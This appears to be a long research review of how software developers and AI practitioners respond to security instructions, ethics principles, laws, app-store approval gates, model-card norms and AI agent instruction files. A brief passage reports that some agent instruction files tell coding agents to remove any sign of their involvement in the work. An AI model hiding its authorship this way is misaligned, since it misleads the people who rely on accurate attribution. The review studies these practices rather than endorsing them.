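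The instruction made a statistically significant difference. Offering €200 instead of €100 did not, though the researchers thought this needed further study. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that the freelancers still produced 25 insecure solutions and only 17 secure ones. According to Sophos News (2019), only 15 of the 43 freelancers used salting. Their work was about as good as the students', so the excuse is not very convincing.

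The instruction got developers to pay attention to security but didn't teach them how to provide it. Eight of the 20 students who received it still failed. Some freelancers used Base64, which makes a password look scrambled but can be reversed by anyone in seconds. Others used methods that had been out of date for years. Deng and colleagues describe the same gap between awareness and knowledge in responsible-AI work.

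Better tools helped with the second problem. Half of the students worked with Spring, a programming framework with secure password storage built in, and the others had to write their own. Among those who achieved any security, all but one of the Spring users scored six out of seven, while the others' scores ranged from two to six. But without the instruction, even the students who had Spring had no reason to look for its secure storage, and they left the passwords insecure.

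The freelance study also shows how easily a customer can accept insecure work. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers asked for secure storage. They then accepted anything that looked hashed, as a client who knew nothing about security might.

This evidence is not enough to conclude that instructions work and codes don't, because the password instruction and the ACM code differed in several ways. The instruction concerned the task at hand, came from whoever had set the work, and named a result that someone could check in the code. The ACM code had none of these advantages, and no experiment here varied them one at a time. The threat of a penalty doesn't easily explain the students' response either, since they had little to lose by ignoring the instruction, although people in a laboratory usually try to do what the researcher asks.

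A vaguer prompt had a much smaller effect. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers asked some developers to write a specification for their password storage. Those developers stored the passwords slightly more securely than the rest (p = .027). A randomly chosen developer who had received the prompt would score better than one who had not about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Overall, only 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% salted them.

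An experiment by Gorski and colleagues, summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of placing guidance in developers' workflow. Gorski's team added a security warning, with advice on what to do, to a programming library, so that developers saw it while writing code. Of those who received the warning, 73% improved their insecure code. However, the advice also made the problem easier to fix, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from the timing.

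## What AI practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Most researchers who study AI practitioners have asked them about their work instead of running experiments like Gorski's. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025, most of which rely on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Researchers held workshops in 26 studies and observed and questioned people at work in only three.

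Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and one trend it reports is growing use of fairness-testing software, some of which Microsoft developed. But the review is not flattering to the industry, and it pairs every success with a problem that undercuts it.

### What changed after 2022

In the studies from 2019 to 2022, practitioners mostly improvised. Developers discovered biases "by happenstance" or began checking for them after a casual chat with colleagues. Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias. Many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them.

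Since 2023, researchers have met people who work only on responsible AI, including engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some teams have a standard procedure for testing fairness, and some companies count documentation towards employees' performance targets. Michael Madaio and colleagues found in 2020 that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, they had found data scientists and product managers who rewrote the checklist items to fit their existing tools.

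Some of this change probably comes from who was available to interview. Once companies employ fairness specialists, researchers can interview them, and a fairness specialist will describe a procedure for testing fairness. A 2024 survey found more concern about fairness than a 2019 one, but the two put different questions to different kinds of respondents, which may explain some of the difference. The best evidence comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

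Awareness has therefore probably risen, but it is hard to say why. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and companies were publishing more policies of their own.

### Shipping usually wins

The new roles have not changed companies' priorities much. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, mention companies giving responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Typically, the team building a model sets the schedule and budget, and the people who check it for bias get whatever time is left, so they run a quick test when they would have preferred a thorough one. If they ask for something that would cost money or delay the launch, their leaders often resist. Some burn out or move to better-resourced work, and those who stay worry that their work is only a formality. Startups find it even harder, because they are trying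 to stay in business and rarely have anyone whose job is responsible AI.

A count of papers can't show how many companies behave this way. People who volunteer to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and so are more likely to resent its low priority. Still, practitioners have made this complaint for six years while job titles, tools and policies multiplied, which suggests that the new staff lack authority. If specialists can advise against a launch but can't block it, their review is not an approval gate. Deng and colleagues report that algorithm review boards remain fairly rare and often have no clear power or place in the development process.

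Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible-AI work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews, model evaluations and launch gates. This fits the idea that it matters where the work sits in a company's workflow, but the evidence comes largely from practitioners' own accounts. Several of the nine practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* wanted common standards like those in the EU AI Act, because without them they had to defend fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance targets.

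### Where practitioners heard of the rules

Practitioners in different countries learned about responsible AI in different ways. In the United States and Britain, many say they realised it mattered when their company issued a policy. In Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and elsewhere in Europe, they often mention GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In Australia, according to Deng and colleagues, the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles shaped what practitioners knew.

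A company policy falls between voluntary and binding, because the company may have been free not to write one but can discipline employees who ignore it.

*Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) also found that practitioners learned about AI ethics principles mainly through their employers. The survey covered 100 practitioners between October 2022 and February 2023. Thirteen said they were very familiar with AI ethics, 41 reasonably familiar, 33 somewhat familiar, and 13 barely or not at all familiar. Only 23 thought that formal education or training prepared them very or extremely well to build ethical AI.

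In a survey by Pant and colleagues, 63 of the 100 practitioners gave workplace rules as a reason, compared with 54 for the news, 49 for personal interest and 17 for customer complaints. The paper reports the figure for workplace rules as 23.16%, but that is a share of all the reasons ticked, and respondents could tick several. The published percentages fit a total of 272 ticks, 63 of them for workplace rules. The paper's finding that only 3.38% of practitioners knew all the principles is also a share of ticks, and the correct figure is about 12%.

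Of the 100 participants, 71 had two years' experience or less, and 83 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### Do developers notice only binding rules?

The Australian finding is evidence against the claim that developers notice only binding rules, because the Australian principles are voluntary. But it is weaker evidence than Deng and colleagues suggest. One study they cite for it is Pant and colleagues' survey, in which only nine of the 100 respondents came from Oceania. Respondents could not choose government principles as a reason for their awareness, and the Australian principles came up because the researchers used them as a checklist. Another is a set of interviews with Australian designers and developers by Conrad Sanderson and colleagues, which also used the principles as its framework, so participants may have discussed them only because the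 researchers asked.

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) provides better evidence from a larger survey of 414 people in 43 countries, conducted in August and September 2024. Of these, 307 had experience developing AI. The survey covered several governance initiatives, including the EU AI Act, which is binding, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is voluntary. About 58% to 62% of those with development experience were at least somewhat familiar with each initiative. If developers noticed only binding rules, far more of them should have been familiar with the AI Act than with the voluntary framework.

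Where people lived made more difference. Europeans were the most familiar with the AI Act, and North Americans were the most familiar with all the other initiatives. But people can be "somewhat familiar" with an initiative without knowing much about it, and the AI Act had entered into force only that August, with most of its duties not yet in effect. The comparison shows that voluntary frameworks can become as well known as a new law, but it can't show that developers act on them as much.

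Baldwin and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with Deng and colleagues' statement that European practitioners are consistently more aware of responsible AI. In the survey, Europeans on average reported the least familiarity with every principle except privacy, where they matched North Americans. The regional difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, so it may be chance, or perhaps people who have had to comply with a rule judge their knowledge of it more strictly. Deng and colleagues drew their conclusion mostly from separate studies in different countries, which didn't ask everyone the same questions.

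The strongest evidence for the effect of binding law comes from the results on privacy. In Deng and colleagues' review, all four studies that compared principles found that practitioners ranked privacy first. In Baldwin and colleagues' experienced group, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with privacy, compared with 76% for democracy and the rule of law. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, found the same pattern among 54 practitioners. When asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% chose privacy and 7% chose autonomy. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues attribute this to data protection law, which leaves companies no choice about paying for privacy, while spending on other principles has to be justified.

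Privacy also has the advantages of being an older concern in computing than most of the others and easier to turn into specific tasks. But in Baldwin and colleagues' survey, Europeans were more likely than North Americans to say they considered privacy in their work, even though they knew no more about it. This would be expected if the law affects what people do more than what they know.

The requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do before engineers build it, showed a similar difference. About 89% of the Europeans named privacy as a priority, compared with 67% of the North Americans. But the groups were tiny, and those percentages could mean just 8 of 9 Europeans and 10 of 15 North Americans.

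### Differences between roles

The people who know most about the principles are not always the ones who test or secure the product. This table shows Baldwin and colleagues' results for respondents with experience developing AI.

| Role | Number | Familiarity with principles | Consider principles at least occasionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | 62 | Highest | 91.5% |
| Researchers and ethicists | 25 | Close behind managers | 90% |
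| Developers and data scientists | 142 | Middling | 85.4% |
| Requirements analysts and product managers | 39 | Middling | 75% |
| Testers and IT maintenance staff | 20 | Middling | 92.3% |
| Security and privacy staff | 13 | Lowest, except on privacy and preventing harm | 91.7% |

The differences in familiarity with principles could be due to chance, but those for laws and frameworks were statistically significant. Managers were again the most familiar, and testers and security staff the least. Yet testers and security staff were as likely as managers to say they considered ethical principles at work. The survey included so few testers and security staff that their exact percentages mean little.

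Developers and testers also look for bias in different ways. The developers' most common method, used by 60%, was to evaluate the model's results. Two-thirds of the testers checked results for vulnerable groups, a method that few developers chose. A company that relied on its developers alone might not notice that a model works well on average but badly for a minority.

Of the 61 managers who answered, 57% said that their company was moderately or extremely effective at putting ethical principles into its products, and 13% called it ineffective. But only about half said that their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with those principles, and without an audit managers probably have little basis for judging effectiveness.

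The requirements analysts' answers were more mixed. Nineteen of the 34 said they always or often included ethical principles in the requirements, and eight said they rarely or never did. Ten thought that ethical requirements hindered the project, though 20 thought they improved it. Their answers matter because engineers have to implement any principle that gets into the requirements.

### How a law can act before anyone enforces it

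Practitioners who want more time or money for responsible AI have to persuade their managers. They may argue that it will protect the company's reputation or that customers are asking for it. Deng and colleagues report that pointing to the law is also a powerful argument, even before it takes effect. Staff tell managers that the company will need this work to operate in a regulated market, which makes it sound less like an ethical extra.

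This seems to work best in companies with established legal and compliance departments, because their executives already pay attention to legal risk and budget for it. The company might then hire a specialist or buy a testing tool, and its engineers would have a new step in their release process. They could follow that step without knowing that a law is the reason for it, so surveys that ask engineers which laws they know can understate a law's effect.

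A company might change its product before any regulator has inspected or fined anyone, because waiting could cost more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a manager thinks a new law may require detailed logs of what an AI system does. Building the logs in now would cost $100,000, and adding them after launch would cost $400,000. If the manager thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, waiting would cost 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000 on average, so building the logs now is cheaper. This holds as long as the chance is above 25%.

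By the same calculation, the effect can disappear if legislators delay the law or seem likely to weaken it, because waiting then costs less. In July 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that simplifies the AI Act's implementation and adjusts some of its main deadlines (EY, *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Anyone who had won a budget by pointing to one of the old deadlines may have found that budget harder to defend.

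Most of the evidence for this effect comes from practitioners describing arguments that they or their colleagues used. They may overestimate how much the law helped, since a company willing to pay might have done so anyway. None of the studies that Deng and colleagues describe compares the budgets of companies facing an upcoming law with those of similar companies that weren't. Staff who argue from compliance may also get only what compliance requires, which could be symbolic.

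### How many companies are preparing for the AI Act

Surveys of companies give some idea of how far the AI Act has had this effect. In 2024, soon after the Act entered into force, the German digital association Bitkom surveyed 602 companies. According to Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*, 24% had begun to engage with it, including 3% that had studied it in depth, and another 24% had never heard of it. The Irish Examiner's *Most financial compliance professionals still unaware of EU rules governing AI* (2025) reports that only 23% of compliance professionals, most of them in financial services, were familiar with the EU's rules, up from 7% a year earlier.

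By early 2026, more than 70% of medium and large Polish companies said they were taking action to meet the Act's requirements, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier (Poland Insight, 2026). The figures come from a survey by EY, a consultancy that advises companies on the Act. "Taking action" could mean anything from a meeting to a redesign. Even so, the increase came before the Act's rules on high-risk systems applied, as one would expect if companies respond to laws in advance.

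*SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a study by the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK), found that half of Dutch small-business entrepreneurs did not know the law and only 2–3% were actively preparing for it. One likely reason for the gap between the two countries is business size, since small businesses rarely have a legal department to alert them. Another is that many of the Dutch businesses only use tools like ChatGPT, so they have less to prepare for than companies that build AI.

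None of these surveys singles out people who build AI. *From Obligation to Specification*, a 2026 survey, comes closer, but it had only 15 respondents, a third of them in research. The App Association, a trade group, reports in *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* that 58% of EU and UK developers had delayed launches because of regulation, and that more than a third had downgraded features. If that is right, binding rules do affect products, though not always in ways regulators would want. But the association campaigns against such rules, and developers who dislike regulation have a reason to blame it for delays.

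Some practitioners say they are familiar with the AI Act, but developers rarely mention it on Hugging Face, a site where they share models and data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that only about 1,500 of more than five million records there mention the Act.

### How far to trust the answers

People tend to give researchers answers that make them look good. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 68% of the experienced group said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work. This is hard to reconcile with the more than 120 papers reporting that companies give ethics work low priority, unless considering a principle often has no effect on the product.

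Morley and colleagues ran a survey and also interviewed six people. Survey respondents, 91% of whom called ethical design very important, said they felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns. The interviewees said the opposite, and several cited Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 became a public dispute, as an example of what can happen to people who speak up. Six interviews can't establish which answer is typical, but an interviewer can ask what happened the last time someone raised a concern instead of relying on people's predictions about whether they would speak up.

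Researchers are sometimes more candid when they are anonymous. Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers how they wrote the ethics statements in their papers. One admitted to lying and to reusing the same two sentences about the work posing no risk, because "the section is an annoyance at best". Writing the statement was part of that researcher's normal workflow and came at the right moment, but it had no effect, presumably because nobody checked it.

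The samples are another weakness. Two-thirds of Baldwin and colleagues' respondents came from Prolific, which let the researchers select people by industry but not by job, so they had to rely on respondents' own descriptions of their roles. The rest answered advertisements on forums and social media. The researchers removed 24 people whose answers seemed to come from an AI system, and may have missed others. They did sensibly leave the word "ethics" out of the invitation so that it would not attract mainly people who cared about the subject.

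### Who is missing from the research

Most of the people in these studies work in Western countries. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but they count only nine studies with participants from Asia. They report that Asian practitioners were often enthusiastic about progress and less concerned about responsible AI. Nine studies are too few to generalise much about Asia, particularly because several governments there regulate AI in quite different ways.

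The studies also largely leave out generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Most concern older systems that make predictions, such as which borrower will repay a loan. A team can test a system like that by comparing its error rates for different groups, but a chatbot can produce almost any text for almost anyone. Practitioners in the few recent studies struggled even to define a fair output. Many also build on a model from another company, so they can't see or change how that company trained it.

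There is almost no survey or interview evidence from inside the frontier developers. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study, and say it is unclear whether findings from other companies apply there. Frontier developers employ more safety researchers than ordinary software companies do, which might give safety work more influence. But they are also racing each other to release models, and pressure to ship is the most common complaint in the literature. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to spend months with the teams that make release decisions, and the companies control that access.

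## Traces in developer forums, code and documentation

Developers leave records of their work when they ask for help on public forums, propose changes to shared code and write documentation for the models they release. Usually nobody has asked them about ethics first, so these records can show whether they raise a concern unprompted. The records are a useful check on what developers say about their own practice, because someone who says in a survey that they always consider privacy may never mention it when asking how to build an app.

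Developers' survey answers sometimes differ in tone from what they write while working on code. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 56 open-source developers and an analysis of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people review before accepting. In the survey, 22 developers expressed negative views of GDPR and eight expressed positive ones. But the text of 15,731 pull requests mentioning GDPR was no more negative than that of other pull requests, and two of the three automated tools that scored it rated it more positive.

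It isn't clear which finding to believe. Three-quarters of the respondents answered public calls on Twitter and Reddit, which may attract people with a grievance. On the other hand, people who want a change accepted have a reason to be polite. The scoring tools also made mistakes, such as treating "fatal" as negative when it described a type of software error.

Traces have other weaknesses. Silence is hard to interpret, since a developer who never mentions privacy on a forum may have settled the matter with a colleague. Frontier developers do most of their work in private, so little of it appears in public records. Most of the research on forums concerns privacy in mobile apps. This research is still useful here, because privacy is among the most common AI principles and app developers have faced several kinds of privacy rules.

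### Apple's approval gate and Android's open market

The closest thing to a test of whether developers respond only to approval gates is a study of two forums for smartphone app developers. Two researchers compared iPhoneDevSDK, an iOS forum, with XDA, the largest English-language forum for Android developers. They searched for threads that discussed privacy, and analysed all 155 on the iOS forum and every third one of the 485 on the Android forum. The iOS threads dated from 2009 to 2015.

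iOS and Android developers did similar work, but only iOS developers faced an approval gate, because Apple's staff had to approve an app before it could appear in the App Store. Google asked Android developers to include features like a privacy policy, but under its agreement with them, it had no obligation to monitor their apps. Google could remove an app after its release, but developers on the forum barely mentioned this possibility.

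Apple's approval process was the most common trigger of privacy discussions among iOS developers. Many threads began when someone asked why Apple had rejected an app. In March 2010, for example, a developer from a small French business complained that Apple had rejected its call-recording app but allowed a similar one. Another member replied that he should have known better. Apple did not publish its review guidelines until that September, so the approval process had developers arguing about privacy before they could read the guidelines.

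Discussion peaked in 2011, as developers tried to work out what the new guidelines meant, and then fell every year. The researchers think it fell because newcomers could look up the old answers. If so, developers may discuss a rule less as they get better at following it, which would make the amount of discussion a poor measure of the rule's influence.

Android developers discussed privacy too, for different reasons. The subject came up most often when somebody promoted an app or modified operating system for its privacy features, often to stand out in a crowded market. Users also raised the subject. When a parent asked why a children's painting app needed access to the child's location, the developer removed the unnecessary permissions. When users objected to another app that needed an internet connection to collect statistics about them, its developer offered to let them connect over wi-fi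 instead of using their mobile data, but kept the tracking.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that developers notice only approval gates. Customers and competition got Android developers to think about privacy, and at least one developer changed a product because of a single complaint.

This doesn't show that these pressures work as well as a gate. Thread counts can't settle the question, because XDA was a much larger forum. The researchers cite a 2015 test in which 73% of the Android apps transmitted users' locations and 49% shared personally identifying information, compared with 47% and 25% of the iOS apps. They believe that Apple's review explains the difference. It probably explains some of it, but iOS also imposed tighter technical limits on apps, and developers who wanted fewer restrictions could choose Android. Apple's review also didn't stop a quarter of the iOS apps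 from sharing identifying information.

The approval gate also seems to have narrowed what developers meant by privacy. Those on the iOS forum largely adopted Apple's definition, which was about telling users what an app collects and getting their consent. Discussions on the Android forum covered more topics, from government surveillance to Google's own power, and led to more varied technical solutions. If developers learn what privacy means from app reviewers, a mistake or omission in the reviewers' rules will spread to many products.

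Apple uses its gate to review other companies' products, so the gate is neither a licensing gate nor an internal launch gate. Like a licence, it lets an outsider refuse a product, which is the similarity that matters most here. But no law required developers to satisfy Apple's reviewers, so the comparison concerns the power to block a release and offers little evidence on whether legal force adds anything.

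### When privacy comes up in ordinary work

In *How Developers Talk About Personal Data*, Li, Louie and colleagues (2020) searched an Android forum on Reddit for mentions of personal data, such as locations, phone numbers and recordings. Searching for the word "privacy" would have found only developers who had already thought of it. They analysed 207 threads containing 4,772 posts, and found in-depth discussion of privacy in 43 threads (21%).

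Most of those discussions were reactions to something outside the developer's project. Li and colleagues put 28 threads in this category. Half were about a new version of Android, and the rest were about app-store policies, users' reviews or, in three cases, privacy laws. More than 80% of the 28 included an in-depth discussion of privacy, compared with around 10% of the threads about planning an app, fixing a technical problem, getting feedback or sharing general information.

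The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of these threads were about new privacy restrictions, such as a ban on collecting a device's permanent identity number, and it would be strange to discuss those without mentioning privacy. The subject seldom came up elsewhere, which is more informative. In 97 threads about ordinary app development, someone described a practice that Li and colleagues considered risky, such as sharing users' data with another company or collecting it in the background. Only 12 of those threads discussed privacy at all, and 11 of the 12 were about keeping data secure, not about whether the app should have it in the first place.

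Many developers resented the restrictions. They complained that the changes required a lot of work and brought them no benefit. Some did not believe that users would benefit either. One pointed out that a limit on background location would stop a navigation app from working when the screen was off, and that users would then blame the app. Another said that Google had approved a request to use a restricted permission and rejected the same request three days later. Google's documentation listed the changes in each version of Android but often did not explain how they would protect anybody.

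A restriction can work even when developers resent it, since a developer who hates losing access to users' identity numbers has still lost it. Some developers defended the changes, and the restrictions also gave developers occasion to challenge each other. When people asked for ways around a restriction, others questioned whether they needed the data and warned that Google might ban their apps.

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask technical questions, platforms again prompted far more privacy questions than laws did directly. *Understanding Privacy-Related Questions on Stack Overflow* (Tahaei, Vaniea and Saphra, 2020) examined what had prompted 294 such questions, the latest from 2019. Feedback from a platform such as Apple, Google or Facebook, often a warning or a refusal to publish an app, prompted 46%. Laws and regulations prompted 2%, or five questions. The rest were grouped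 under personal or business reasons, along with questions that gave no reason.

Those five questions probably understate the influence of law. For example, Google required a privacy policy from any app that used sensitive permissions. A developer who asked how to write one would count as responding to Google, even if Google had introduced the requirement with regulators in mind.

Some questions also came from developers who cared about privacy without any obvious pressure to do so. Tahaei and colleagues classed 71 of the 294 questions as attempts to protect people's data, for example by collecting less of it or hiding names and card numbers. Another 18 ignored the principles of privacy-conscious design, including requests for ways around a platform's protections.

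### Compulsory privacy labels are often wrong

Since 2022, Google Play has required every developer who publishes an app to fill in a form stating what data the app collects, what it shares and why. Google reviews the form before approving the app and shows the answers to users as a privacy label. This is about as favourable a position as a disclosure rule can have, because developers cannot release an app without completing the form.

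The labels are still unreliable. Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, cite their own earlier finding that none of the 20 most downloaded apps on Google Play had disclosed its data collection correctly. Shinkle, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *No Privacy for Privates*, inspected the code of 242 apps marketed to people connected with the US armed forces and recorded what the apps transmitted when run. They found that 40% collected more than their developers had disclosed. Neither group is typical of the whole store, but the most popular apps might be expected to have the most help with compliance.

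To find out why developers get the form wrong, Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed 172 online discussions involving another 642. The most common difficulty, in 106 of the discussions, was working out which data to report. Apps usually contain code from other companies, for example to show advertisements or maps, and the app's developer may not know what that code collects. Google rejected one app because its developer had not declared that Google Maps, which the app used, collected users' locations. Shinkle and colleagues similarly found an app containing third-party code that its developer did not know about. The code had come in through another company's software, and the developer removed it after the researchers pointed it out.

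Some developers put little effort into the form. Of the 41 developers surveyed, 15 said they did not sort their app's data into Google's categories at all. They may have ticked everything, ticked nothing or guessed, though some of them believed their apps collected no data. One developer had built a bot to fill in the form. Others said their company's compliance team handled it, so the engineers who knew what the app did may never have seen the form.

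The form did change some products. One developer tried to avoid it by not collecting any data, even though this made the app worse to use. That is arguably a success for privacy, but it would not show up in a study of label accuracy.

Google's ability to check the answers seems limited. Khedkar and colleagues found developers asking about messages in which Google said it had detected undisclosed data leaving users' phones, so Shinkle and colleagues' claim that the labels rely entirely on what developers report, without automated auditing, seems too strong. But developers most often attributed rejections to a mismatch between the form and the app's privacy policy. A reviewer can find such a mismatch without knowing what the app does, and a developer can fix it by editing the form or the policy rather than the app.

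This is partly symbolic compliance, but much of it looks more like ignorance. A larger penalty would give developers a stronger reason to investigate the code they borrow, but it would not help much when the company that wrote the code has not documented what the code collects. Several developers reported this problem.

### Code changed for data protection law

Pull requests are better evidence than forum posts that a rule has reached the product, because they contain the change itself. Franke and colleagues studied 15,731 GDPR-related pull requests made between April 2016 and January 2024 in 6,513 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. They compared them with the same number of other pull requests from the same projects.

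The GDPR-related pull requests were larger. The median one added 57 lines of code and altered four files, compared with 19 lines and two files for the others. The median time open was 418 days for GDPR-related pull requests and less than two days for the others, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The test statistic that Franke and colleagues report implies that a randomly chosen GDPR-related pull request would have stayed open longer than a randomly chosen other one only about 57% of the time. They describe all the differences as small.

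The existence of these changes is striking because open-source licences typically disclaim legal responsibility and many contributors are volunteers. But a company that uses open-source code in its product still has to comply with the law, and may ask for changes or make them itself. In this way, a law can affect engineers whom no regulator would inspect.

Some of the changes were only symbolic compliance. One contributor wrote that the purpose of a change was to "avoid lawsuits by mentioning cookies thing". Franke and colleagues did not assess how many of the requests improved anyone's privacy. Their search found only requests that used the term "GDPR", so it would have missed a developer who started deleting old data because of the law but didn't mention it.

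### How completely developers fill in model cards

The model cards that accompany published AI models put the principle of transparency into practice, and most developers can leave sections blank without penalty. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card as of October 2022, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

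Developers were much more willing to describe how they built a model than what was wrong with it. The table gives the share of cards in which Liang and colleagues detected each kind of section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 74.3% | 81% |
| **Limitations** | 17.4% | 39% |
| **Evaluation** | 15.4% | 47% |
| **Environmental impact** | 2.0% | 9% |

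The environmental sections illustrate what workflow placement can do. Liang and colleagues found 639 of them, but 542 appeared to come from two tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Without those, only 97 of more than 32,000 cards would have had such a section. The tools therefore produced far more disclosure than asking developers to write about the environment had. But a section that a tool fills in doesn't show whether the developer read it or would have used less energy because of it.

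Developers also have a selfish reason to write a good model card. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. It is a little surprising that so many developers don't do this, though those who published a model for their own use may not care about downloads.

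More recent figures vary widely. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for about 17% of them and an assessment of safety risks for about 10%. By contrast, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports some discussion, often superficial, of safety evaluation in about 65% of 100 model cards and of bias in about 60%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models.

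Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The two small samples included only models with cards, and one included only popular models, whose developers write more. Erfan and colleagues' tool may also have missed some information. It found energy use reported for only 0.02% of models, a hundredth of the share that Liang and colleagues found among cards in 2022, and it is unlikely that nearly everyone stopped reporting it. For the same reason, the two large studies' similar figures for limitations are not good evidence that nothing has changed since 2022.

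Most published models seem to come with little information about their risks, and the most popular ones with more. Popularity and documentation probably reinforce each other, and well-known models are also more likely to come from organisations with the staff to write a proper model card.

### Ethics in the instructions for AI agents

Developers now hand much of their programming to AI coding agents, which can write, test and submit code with varying amounts of supervision. They put instruction files alongside the code to control how an agent works. The agent reads these files as it carries out a task, so they are an unusually direct record of what developers want at that moment.

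For *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 GitHub projects in August 2026. They used two language models to look for statements matching any of Australia's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles, and checked samples by hand. The models found at least one match in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. They missed some matches and flagged some statements that didn't match, and correcting for the reported error rates would lower the share of files to about 38%.

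The matches were very uneven across the principles:

| Principle | Share of files | What the instructions typically require |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| **Transparency** | 16.0% | Explain changes and report failures honestly |
| **Privacy and security** | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of the code |
| **Reliability and safety** | 14.4% | Avoid destructive commands and run the tests |
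| **Fairness** | 5.6% | Translate text and support disabled users |
| **Contestability** | 1.2% | Let people challenge or undo the agent's decisions |
| **Human-centred values** | 1.2% | Leave authorship and choices to people |
| **Wellbeing** | 0.6% | Don't overload the project's volunteers |

More than a third of the files contain concrete instructions of a kind that the Australian government would like to see, though no law requires them. This is consistent with voluntary principles having an effect, but it does not show that the principles caused the instructions. Gao and colleagues looked for similar content and did not ask why developers had written it, and they acknowledge that some of it may simply be good software engineering. For example, programmers had reasons to keep passwords out of shared code long before governments published AI principles.

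Some developers added rules in response to accidents and recorded the reason in the file. One file blocks a command for discarding changes because it had "caused work loss multiple times", and another forbids putting passwords in comments because people had so often published real ones that way.

The pattern of matches also suggests that the principles had little influence on what developers wrote. Gao and colleagues read 702 samples closely and found that 57% named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20% named the software's users or society. None of the 93 samples on fairness concerned discrimination or bias, even though the Australian principle explicitly covers unfair discrimination. If developers had started from the published principles, at least a few would probably have copied that part. They wrote something closer to what they would want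 anyway, an agent that doesn't break their project or falsely report that it ran the tests.

Developers' interests can also conflict with a principle. Of 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, six included instructions for the agent to remove any sign of its involvement.

Researchers would need more than a resemblance to show that a framework had an effect. They could look for files that cite the framework, or check whether matching instructions became more common in the countries where it applied after it was published. Australia published its principles in 2019, before most of these agents existed, so a simple before-and-after comparison isn't possible. A future revision of the principles might allow one.

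The most common instruction is a small approval gate, which requires the agent to get a person's permission before doing something. It appeared in 57 of the 95 samples on accountability, usually for applying a change or taking a step that would be hard to reverse. Only 15 required a person to review the result. Developers evidently value a gate when they would have to fix any mistakes themselves. It is less clear whether they read what they approve, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people using AI assistants wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure.

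These gates may also fail, because most of them are only written instructions. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions, and an agent can overlook one or follow a conflicting one that it reads elsewhere. Developers can instead enforce some rules with permission settings or with hooks, scripts that run automatically and can block an action. For example, a developer who wants to approve every change before the agent publishes it can change a setting so that the agent has to ask. Hooks, settings and files connecting the agent to other tools made up only 1.4% of the files with a match, though the language models may have missed rules that developers had expressed in code.

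## Before-and-after comparisons when a check was moved or made compulsory

The same rule can be written as a line in an agent's instruction file or enforced by a setting that stops the agent. To measure how much the difference matters, researchers would need to compare how the same people respond to the same request in each form. Software companies and medical journals have come close to this several times, though none set out to run an experiment.

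### Facebook's bug reports

Infer is a static analysis tool, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it. Facebook bought the start-up behind it in 2013 and at first ran it every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers did almost nothing about them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, so inaccuracy doesn't explain why the developers didn't act.

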